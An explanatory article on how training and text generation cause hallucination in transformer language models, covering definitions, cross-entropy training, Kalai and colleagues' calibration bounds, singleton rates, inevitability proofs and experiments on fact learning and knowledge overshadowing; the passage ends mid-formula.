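# How training and text generation cause hallucination in transformer language models

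## Hallucination, clean data and how a language model writes

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It writes by making these predictions one after another. Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their output is fluent and mostly correct, but some of it is false, and the false sentences read just like the true ones. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is presented as fact but is false or not supported by the model's source.

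In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The web is full of errors, and a language model trained on it repeats some of them. Models also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. If a model gives three wrong birthdays for one computer scientist, for example, it is unlikely to have copied them all from the web. Models would produce such falsehoods even if every sentence in their training text were true, because of how training fits a model to text and how the model then generates text.

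### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. The term then spread to summarization and other tasks in which a model works from a source. Later work on these tasks usually starts from the definition in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which describes hallucinated text as "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and divides it into two types.

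An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a news text gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that a reader cannot check against the source. The same text mentions that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, without naming a country, and the summary reports that China has started them. Nothing in the source supports that claim, though it may well be true, and Ji and colleagues note that such additions can even be useful.

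Definitions of hallucination differ when a chatbot answers from memory, with no source to contradict. Some compare the answer with facts about the world. For example, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, which covers statements that conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier text or established knowledge. They also include claims that nobody can verify, though they acknowledge that others would exclude these.

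*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the answer with the training data and the user's input. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it a year later about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model names Tokyo, its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination by this definition. A model does hallucinate if it describes the unique collection of novels in a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore.

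Liu and colleagues argue that these disputes are about the choice of reference. Suppose a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarization might call that a hallucination, while a researcher in question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state which reference world determines what is true, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that this choice affects what a benchmark measures.

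Most of the disagreement goes away, though, when the training text is clean. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the text contains only truths, a factual error cannot be grounded in it, so the error is a hallucination whether one compares it with the world or with the training data. Lucky guesses are still in dispute. If a model correctly guesses a birthday that was not in the training text, for example, the answer is true but nothing in the text supports it.

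### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at the current one, in amounts that depend on the content. For example, the vector at a verb can take in information about the person named before it. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

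After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which covers every token that could follow the prefix (all the text so far). In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the prefix "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their toy model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33.

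The chain rule of probability extends this from single tokens to whole texts. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, the model's probability is the product of its predictions along the way:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to make the training text more probable. It does so by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the same factors:

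L = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in the text. It has no term for truth, so it treats true and false sentences the same way, and it weights the tokens of a birth date the same as a comma.

Developers first train the model with this loss on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. This stage, pretraining, yields a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages of post-training: training on instructions paired with responses, training toward responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

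### One sentence in training and in use

In this example, the training text contains the sentence "Ilse Varnholt was born on 14 March 1931." Each word and number counts as one token. The person and the probabilities are invented.

In training, the model receives the prefix "Ilse Varnholt was born on" and returns a probability distribution spread thinly over the days of the month, with 0.06 on "3" and 0.04 on "14". The true next token is "14", so the loss is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. If the model had put 0.9 on "14", the loss would have been about 0.1. The training program calculates how each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts the weights slightly, so that "14" would get a little more probability next time.

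For the next prediction, the prefix is "Ilse Varnholt was born on 14". The model had given "3" the highest probability, but the training program ignores the guess and supplies the true text, a method called teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game devised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A player guesses a passage piece by piece and, after each mistake, hears the right answer before going on.

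Now a user types "Ilse Varnholt was born on" and asks the finished model to continue. One training step changes the weights very little, so suppose "3" is still slightly more likely than any other token. A decoding procedure has to pick one token, either by taking the most likely or by sampling from the probabilities. It picks "3", and the program adds "3" to the prefix. The model then predicts what follows "born on 3", so it can no longer produce the correct date.

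| Next token to predict | Prefix in training | Prefix in generation |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Ilse Varnholt was born on | Ilse Varnholt was born on |
| Month | Ilse Varnholt was born on 14 | Ilse Varnholt was born on 3 |
| Year | Ilse Varnholt was born on 14 March | Ilse Varnholt was born on 3 May |
| Full stop | Ilse Varnholt was born on 14 March 1931 | Ilse Varnholt was born on 3 May 1931 |

Every step in the right-hand column is a sensible continuation of the step above it. The nearly flat distribution over days fairly reflected how little information the model had. The finished sentence doesn't show that uncertainty, because "3 May 1931" looks the same whether the day had a probability of 0.06 or 0.96.

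### Error-free data can still have gaps

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They call the training data "error-free" when p(E) = 0, where p is the distribution that the training text comes from. This means that a text drawn from p is never an error.

This condition doesn't specify how much the valid texts must cover. An error-free collection stays error-free if we delete every mention of Varnholt's birth date. A user can still ask for the date, and the model has learned from thousands of other biographies that a date follows "was born on", so it writes one. Keeping one mention among trillions of tokens may not help much either, because a single training step changes the weights so little.

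Gaps in clean training data do not by themselves make false statements inevitable. A model could avoid them by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its training text, but it would be a poor model of language. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of models that fit the text well. They treat clean data as the favorable case because real training text contains errors and half-truths, which should push the error rate higher.

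### An early test: the ToTTo dataset

Well before that proof, researchers had practical reasons to doubt how much clean data could help. In the 2010s they trained models to describe tables in words, often using text that did not match the tables. One such dataset, WIKIBIO, paired the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the first sentence of the article. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of those sentences contained information missing from the box. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information that is not in the box. When such a model hallucinated, researchers could not tell whether the model or the data was the cause.

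Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a dataset, *ToTTo*, to separate the two. The task was to write one sentence about a Wikipedia table, given a set of highlighted cells. The researchers collected real Wikipedia sentences that overlapped with a table. Annotators highlighted the cells that supported each sentence, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of pairs in which the table supported nothing. The annotators then deleted every phrase that the highlighted cells did not support, which changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. They also replaced unclear pronouns with names, and a second group corrected the grammar.

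One original sentence described the sprinter Gabriele Becker winning a German under-23 title before going to the 1995 World Championships. The title was not in the table, so the final sentence describes only Becker competing at the championships, individually and in the relay. The cleaned training set contained 120,761 examples.

Parikh and colleagues then trained several models on it, and human judges rated 500 outputs from each of the best two, both transformers. A sentence counted as faithful only if the table or a human-written reference supported every piece of information in it. By this standard, 76.2% and 73.6% of the two models' outputs were faithful, compared with 93.6% of the human references. On tables whose set of headers did not appear in the training data, the models' figures fell to 74.2% and 66.6%. One output described Western Province's 17–6 defeat in the 1939 Currie Cup,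 a South African rugby competition, as a win in the first Currie Cup.

The cleaning was imperfect, since about 6% of the references also failed, but that does not obviously explain why the models failed about a quarter of the time. The inputs are a bigger worry. The models saw only the highlighted cells and their headers, because feeding in whole tables gave much worse scores. Yet some target sentences depended on the whole table, such as one stating that a motorcycle season had six races, which a reader would get by counting rows. Such sentences are true of the table but go beyond what the model saw, so some of the old mismatch between source and target survived the cleaning. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) also reports that ToTTo's inputs are often faulty. Models from 2020 still hallucinated often on this one narrow task after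 careful cleaning of the target sentences, but the percentages do not show how often current systems hallucinate.

### Causes outside the data

Ji and colleagues took ToTTo as evidence that data is only one source of hallucination, and they listed four more that arise in training and inference (running a trained model). They wrote the list with encoder-decoder models in mind, in which an encoder turns the source into vectors and a separate decoder attends to those vectors as it writes the output. The GPT, Claude and Llama models have only a decoder, so the same layers process the source, the question and the answer so far as one prefix.

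The first cause on the list is imperfect representation. The encoder may learn wrong correlations from the training data and so represent its input incorrectly. A decoder-only model can make the same error, but the fault may lie in any layer because the model has no separate encoder.

Erroneous decoding covers two problems. The decoder may attend to the wrong part of the source, or of the prefix in a current model, and mix up two similar people or things. The method of choosing tokens can also increase hallucination. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which sampling methods that made text more varied were associated with more hallucination. This concern applies directly to current models, which also sample tokens from a distribution.

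Exposure bias is the mismatch, shown in the table above, between learning from true prefixes in training and having to continue the model's own prefixes in generation. Pretraining still uses teacher forcing, so the mismatch remains, although reinforcement learning now also trains models on text they wrote themselves. How much harm the mismatch does has to be measured.

The last cause is a preference for parametric knowledge (facts stored in the model's weights) over facts in the source. This still matters when a chatbot summarizes a document or answers from search results. Without a document, the chatbot has to rely on its weights, and the fact may never have been stored there or may come out wrong. Ji and colleagues' four causes do not include facts that the model never learned. Three years later, Bang and colleagues put "unseen or limited knowledge" first in their list of the sources of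 hallucination in large language models.

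## Why fitting error-free text still yields false statements

Gaps in error-free training text do not explain false statements on their own, because a model could always admit that it does not know. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) completes the explanation by proving that a model that predicts text well will also produce certain kinds of falsehood, even if it was trained only on true text. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that are asked questions and can give answers such as "I don't know". The main theorems are the same, but numbered differently, in their September 2025 preprint and the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

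### Judging texts and writing them

The proof compares writing with a task that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", in which a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) decides whether a given text is valid or an error. Writing is in a sense harder, because the model has to avoid every error it could have written.

As before, V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and p is the distribution of the training text, with p(E) = 0. Let p̂ be the distribution that the trained model has learned, and let |V| and |E| be the sizes of the two sets. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

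err = p̂(E)

Half of the classifier's test consists of valid texts, which come up as often as they do in p. The other half consists of errors, all equally likely. A particular valid text x therefore comes up with probability p(x)/2, and a particular error with probability 1/(2|E|). Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. It labels a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of the test it gets wrong. Theorem 1 of the *Nature* version, which is Corollary 1 in the preprint, holds for any model whatsoever:

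err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, compares the model with the training text. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 sentences that could give Ilse Varnholt's birthday, and only "14 March" is true. A model that knows nothing about her gives each sentence a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every sentence an error. That label is correct for the 364 false sentences and wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No sentence is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

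### The proof

The proof splits the texts at the threshold into T, the texts above it, and B, those at or below it. The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error in T or by rejecting a valid text in B.

Each error in T has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, but comes up in the test with only half of 1/|E|. Adding up all such errors gives

p̂(E ∩ T) ≥ 2 × (classifier's mistakes in T)

A valid text comes up in the test with half its probability in the training text. Twice the classifier's mistakes in B therefore equals p(V ∩ B), which is the same as p(B) because the training text contains no errors. By the definition of δ, p(B) is at most p̂(B) + δ. The model's own probability in B, p̂(B), goes partly to errors and partly to valid texts. There are at most |V| valid texts in B, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their share is at most |V|/|E|. This gives

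2 × (classifier's mistakes in B) ≤ p̂(E ∩ B) + |V|/|E| + δ

Adding the two lines gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the theorem.

The second line shows where the false statements come from. Some of the training text consists of true statements that the model cannot distinguish from false ones. A model that matches the training text must give this whole group, true and false together, about as much probability as the true statements have in the training text. Few statements in the group are true, so they receive only a small share of that probability, and the rest goes to false ones.

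Theorem 2 of the *Nature* version (Theorem 1 in the preprint) extends this result to questions. The ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound gives little information if δ is large, so the argument depends on how training affects δ. δ is a weak measure of calibration. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A small δ requires only that two totals agree at a single threshold. Even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of 0.

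Kalai and colleagues show that the cross-entropy loss pushes δ toward zero. Suppose the model gives the texts in T a total probability of 0.6, but they make up 0.7 of the training text. Now multiply the probability of every text in T by a number s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Apart from a constant, the loss is

L(s) = −p(T) × ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T))

At s = 1, the current model, the slope of this function is p̂(T) − p(T), or −0.1. Raising s slightly would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The size of the slope is δ, which is zero only when the two totals are equal. This argument requires that the network be flexible enough to make this adjustment and that training get close to a minimum, which are mild assumptions for a large model.

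Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities for the answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same as calibration over the texts a model generates, so the measurements support the premise only indirectly.

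### Facts that appear once

How often a model errs depends on how hard the classification is. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so err_iiv is low, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Theorem 3 of the *Nature* version (Theorem 2 in the preprint) deals with arbitrary facts like birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the other questions. For each question, the training text contains the correct answer with some fixed probability and an abstention otherwise.

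A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the N training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. If m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Facts seen once determine the error rate because they can be used to estimate how much the training set has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one example is removed at random from the training set, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the set is the singleton rate. It is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be about a fact the model has never seen, called the missing mass.

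The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* completes the proof. The training data contains no information about the answers to unseen questions, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn after training. Suppose the model accepts a share q of all possible dates for an unseen person. It then rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and accepts a random wrong date with probability q. Each case makes up half of the test, so the model gets half of the test wrong on average, whatever q is. Theorem 2 doubles that half, so the missing mass counts in full toward the error rate.

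It follows that the errors in this proof fall on facts the model never saw, while the singletons only indicate how many of those there are. The supplement makes this concrete with an algorithm that nearly attains the bound. The algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data, including those that appear once. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training text does for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with a probability of at least 99% its error rate is at most

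sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N

where M is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. Real models also fail to retain some of the facts they have seen once, which adds further errors.

The algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to prevent false statements. A calibrated model abstains as often as the text does, regardless of which facts it has learned. Obituaries nearly always give a date of birth, so a model trained on them will give one too, even when it hasn't learned the right date.

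### The bound for birthdays

A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so 2/m is about 0.005. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20 and δ is 0.

| Training examples (N) | Finite-sample term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The finite-sample term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, accounts for chance: the singletons in a particular sample may overstate the missing mass, and the true dates may happen to be the ones to which the model assigns more probability. The 35 comes from requiring 99% confidence. The term is conservative, so at 100,000 examples the theorem gives no guarantee, although a calibrated model would probably still make many errors. At 100 million examples, the memorizing algorithm's error rate is at most about 0.20, so the lower and upper bounds are close.

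Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The first 20% is the singleton rate, which is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose a training set has ten examples, of which six give Einstein's birthday, two give another physicist's, and the last two each give the birthday of a different person. The singleton rate is 2/10, although half of the four distinct facts appear only once. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up, rather than counting each person equally.

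The theorem also fits the fact that models rarely get capital cities wrong. Nearly every capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate for capitals is about zero and the theorem sets no meaningful minimum on the error rate.

### How realistic the premises are

The theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, which holds if a question demands a fixed date format. Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucination when a fact can be written in several ways. Varied wording also makes singletons hard to count on the real web. One page may give a person's date of birth and another their age on a certain day, and an accurate count would have to recognize these as the same fact. Kalai and Vempala faced a similar problem in defining calibration. Trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were well calibrated word by word but mostly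 wrote gibberish, so Kalai and Vempala defined calibration over the facts in a text rather than its tokens.

The premise that facts follow no pattern fits some kinds of fact much better than others. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can infer such a fact, and they suggest that perhaps half of all posts of this kind appear only once. A model can derive statements such as 572 < 120523 from a rule, so the bound does not apply to them. Many facts lie in between. A first name is a clue to the decade of a person's birth, for example, and a model that uses such clues will guess right more often than the theorem allows for.

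Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but both papers acknowledge that the singleton bound does not explain them. Authors, publishers and libraries all list these works, so few references should be singletons. Both papers suggest that the errors come from the model itself, for instance because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

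The theorem also assumes that users ask each question as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the assumption fails. That seems likely for users who ask about obscure people, but the rate could be lower if most users ask about celebrities.

The proof applies even if a model does not write word by word. It treats the model as a distribution over whole texts, which the chain rule can always split into next-token predictions. A system that produced whole documents at once would face the same bound if it fitted the training text equally well. Kalai and colleagues compare word-by-word generation to human speech, which is also produced one word at a time. But Kalai and Vempala grant that writing this way may cause errors beyond the statistical ones, because a transformer has limited computation per token and may start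 a sentence that it cannot truthfully finish.

### Experiments on singletons and calibration

Nobody outside the large laboratories can count the singletons in a commercial model's training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built their own data instead so that they could set the singleton rate. They call singletons "monofacts".

The researchers began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a film record with six entries: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They repeated some facts more often than others, drew 10,000 training examples, and had each model generate 10,000 records. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true records. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

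With perfect calibration, the bound would require the hallucination rate to rise about as much as the singleton rate. The slope of one half is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. The singleton rate alone therefore does not predict how much a model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, so they used the theorem as a guide rather than testing it as an equation.

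The researchers then kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately worsened the calibration by giving extra weight to a random subset of the training examples. In some bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved hallucination. The researchers explain that the model becomes overconfident about the facts given extra weight, so it less often generates the uncertain statements among which it can't distinguish true from false.

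To test whether this holds for transformers, they fine-tuned two sizes of T5, an encoder-decoder model, and two of GPT-2, a decoder-only model, on synthetic biographies with seven attributes each. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again went with less hallucination. For the small T5 at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions, such as when a person was born, stayed about the same.

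In GPT-2, by contrast, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the models. The theorem does not account for any effect of timing. Today's chatbots have the same decoder-only design as GPT-2, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to them.

The experiments measure hallucination by errors in free generation, where the subject is not specified, so a model that keeps returning to a few biographies it has learned well will score better without having learned any more facts. Miao and Kearns raise this concern and compare it to an experiment in which Anthropic amplified one feature inside a Claude model, which then kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Still, the experiments support the theory's two main claims, that rare facts increase hallucination and that a model can reduce it by departing from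 the distribution of its training text.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Others have used quite different arguments to conclude that it is.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, leave probability out altogether. In their setting, a function f gives the one correct output for every input, and all the training examples are correct. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, its output still differs from f on at least one input. The proof uses the diagonal method with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

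1. List every version of every model, at each stage of its training, and list all possible inputs.
2. Choose f so that its output on input 1 differs from that of version 1, its output on input 2 differs from that of version 2, and so on. Every version is now wrong at least once.
3. To get infinitely many errors, choose the output on input n so that it differs from those of all versions up to n. Version 5, for example, is then wrong on every input from the fifth onward.

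The proof applies to any computer program, but it defines the correct answers, f, specifically so that the models fail, and those answers have no established connection to the questions people ask. Its definition of hallucination is also very broad, because it includes any output that differs from f's, even "I don't know."

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users enter input 1 with probability 1/2, input 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. A model that fails on every input after input 20 fails on infinitely many inputs, yet a user would see a failure only about once in a million tries. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability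 of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are.

Their proof uses a program that memorizes question-answer pairs and returns empty text for everything else. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with question length, and they show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. They conclude that practical hallucinations come from the data or the algorithm, not from computability. This is consistent with the singleton bound, because a training set large enough to repeat every question many times would contain almost no singletons. Real training sets repeat obscure facts far less often than that.

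### Avoiding errors and covering the truth

Researchers have also studied what a model would have to give up to stop making errors. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent reveals the strings one at a time, and the generator has to produce new strings from the same set. In an older version of the game, the player has to name the language, which is impossible for many lists, even fairly simple ones. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list, some generator stops making errors after a finite number of steps.

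*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method works. At each step, the generator keeps only languages that contain all the strings seen so far. It arranges some of these in a chain, where each language is a subset of the one before, and picks a new string from a language far along the chain. The true language eventually joins the chain, and every language after it is a subset of it, so strings from those later languages are valid. However, the generator draws on an ever smaller part of the true language. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this trade-off between validity and breadth is necessary.

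Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of possible languages, a model that writes token by token cannot have breadth without hallucinating. Breadth means being able to produce every valid string the model has not yet seen. If a model had breadth and made no errors, its possible outputs would match the unseen part of the true language exactly. A player could then identify the language by checking which strings the model can produce, but identifying the language is impossible for these lists.

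No user needs full breadth, meaning a model that could state every truth. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) reports a result by Kleinberg and Wei on partial breadth. For every countable list of languages, some generator eventually stops making errors and still covers at least an eighth of the true language in the long run. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies generators that may keep making errors at some fixed rate. For every such rate, there are lists that a generator can handle at that rate but not at a lower one. It is not yet known when a higher error rate allows more breadth.

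Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a generator can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable list if it sees both valid strings and invalid strings labeled as such. Pretraining doesn't provide these labels, but feedback in post-training can.

### Giving up calibration, or giving up new statements

Kalai and Vempala's theorem leaves open whether a badly calibrated model could escape its bound. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration alone does not help. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contains only truths. They prove that the reverse almost always holds. A model that innovates hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of statements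 the model has not seen.

They also give a lower bound on how much the model hallucinates. For example, if unseen statements outnumber facts by 365 to 1, then with 95% confidence at least 94% of the probability the model assigns to unseen statements goes to false ones. This holds for any amount of training data.

The result depends on a strong assumption, which Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for a new sum or a summary of a new document, where a model can work out the answer. Much of what people want from a chatbot is work like sums and summaries. To test a setting where the assumption fails, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated sentences that were new closely tracked the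 share that human and AI judges rejected. However, the judges decided only whether a sentence could be a review, not whether it was true, and such simple models often produce nonsense when they write new sentences.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would even innovate, because its calculator would correctly answer sums that are not in the training text. Das and Srivastava's result does not rule out such a program, because their premise fails for sums.

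Their theorem does not rule out such a program, because its δ is large. Suppose half of the training examples about Varnholt give her birthday and the other half say that nobody knows it. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. But it puts all of its probability on a reply found in only half of the examples, so δ is 0.5, and the lower bound on its error rate drops to just below zero. Cross-entropy training would push this model toward giving dates. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated.

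"Poorly calibrated" here means only that δ is large. δ measures how much a model's writing differs from its training text, not whether the model can tell how likely it is to be right. A model could judge its own knowledge very well and use that judgment to abstain, and those abstentions would make its δ large. The database program achieves its reliability by answering very few questions. A useful assistant would have to abstain only where it lacks the fact. That behavior has to come from post-training, which can also reward guessing.

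## How facts are learned, confused and overwritten during training

The proofs about calibrated models start from an already trained model, so they do not cover how training adds facts to the model through many small changes to its weights. Experiments that follow this process have found errors that the proofs do not predict, again with training text that contains no false statements.

### From general patterns to individual people

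In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A program wrote the biographies by putting each attribute into one of many sentence templates. The researchers tested the models on wordings that had not appeared in training for that person, so memorizing sentences was not enough to do well. They compared each model's loss with that of an ideal model that predicts from how common each date or city is, without information about any individual.

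Learning had three phases. In a short first phase, the models learned which attribute values are common, and they predicted as well as possible without knowing anything about individual people. Their loss then plateaued for a time nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. The models started to connect names with attributes only after this plateau.

Attention changes during the plateau. To recall a birth date, a model has to bring information from the name to the position where it predicts the date. Until attention does this, the correction for a wrong date spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model learned without a plateau.

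A model on the plateau resembles the one in the Varnholt example, which spread its probability thinly over the days of the month. But once the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data. Suppose all 365 birthdays are equally common. A calibrated model with no information about a stranger's birthday gives every date the same probability, so its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. If a model gives one wrong date a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates, its loss is about 8.2.

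Both models would usually state a false date, but only the calibrated one would give it a suitably low probability. The models' confidence was still lower for unfamiliar people than for people they had learned about.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data more often than others, presumably because the attention patterns learned from the frequent people also work for the rest. But the models then took longer to learn facts about the people who appeared rarely. The models had about 44 million parameters and were trained on one kind of text, so the phases may be less distinct in a commercial model that learns many things at once.

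### Frequent facts displace rare ones

A model can also get a fact wrong that was in its training text, because a similar but more common fact takes its place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this "knowledge overshadowing". It occurs when a prompt sets two conditions, A and B, but the model answers almost as if it had seen only A:

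P(answer | A and B) ≈ P(answer | A)

For example, researchers asked OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 relevant mentions for men in the training data and none for women.

To test whether frequency causes such errors, researchers fine-tuned several models on invented facts, making one kind of fact 10 to 100 times as common as another. The training data contained the right answers to both common and rare prompts. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to a rare prompt, divided by how often it gave that answer correctly to a common prompt. On questions about when events happened, this rate for Llama-2-7B was 45.7% when the common facts were 10 times as frequent and 70.5% when they were 100 times as frequent.

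A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the effect with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". A model that has seen the first phrase far more often may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Two ratios describe the imbalance. P is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets it apart, so L is 2 for "Happy Groundhog" if each word is one token. In models trained from scratch on random token sequences, the error rate R rose with the logarithm of each ratio. For P, the fitted law is

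R = α × log(P/P₀)

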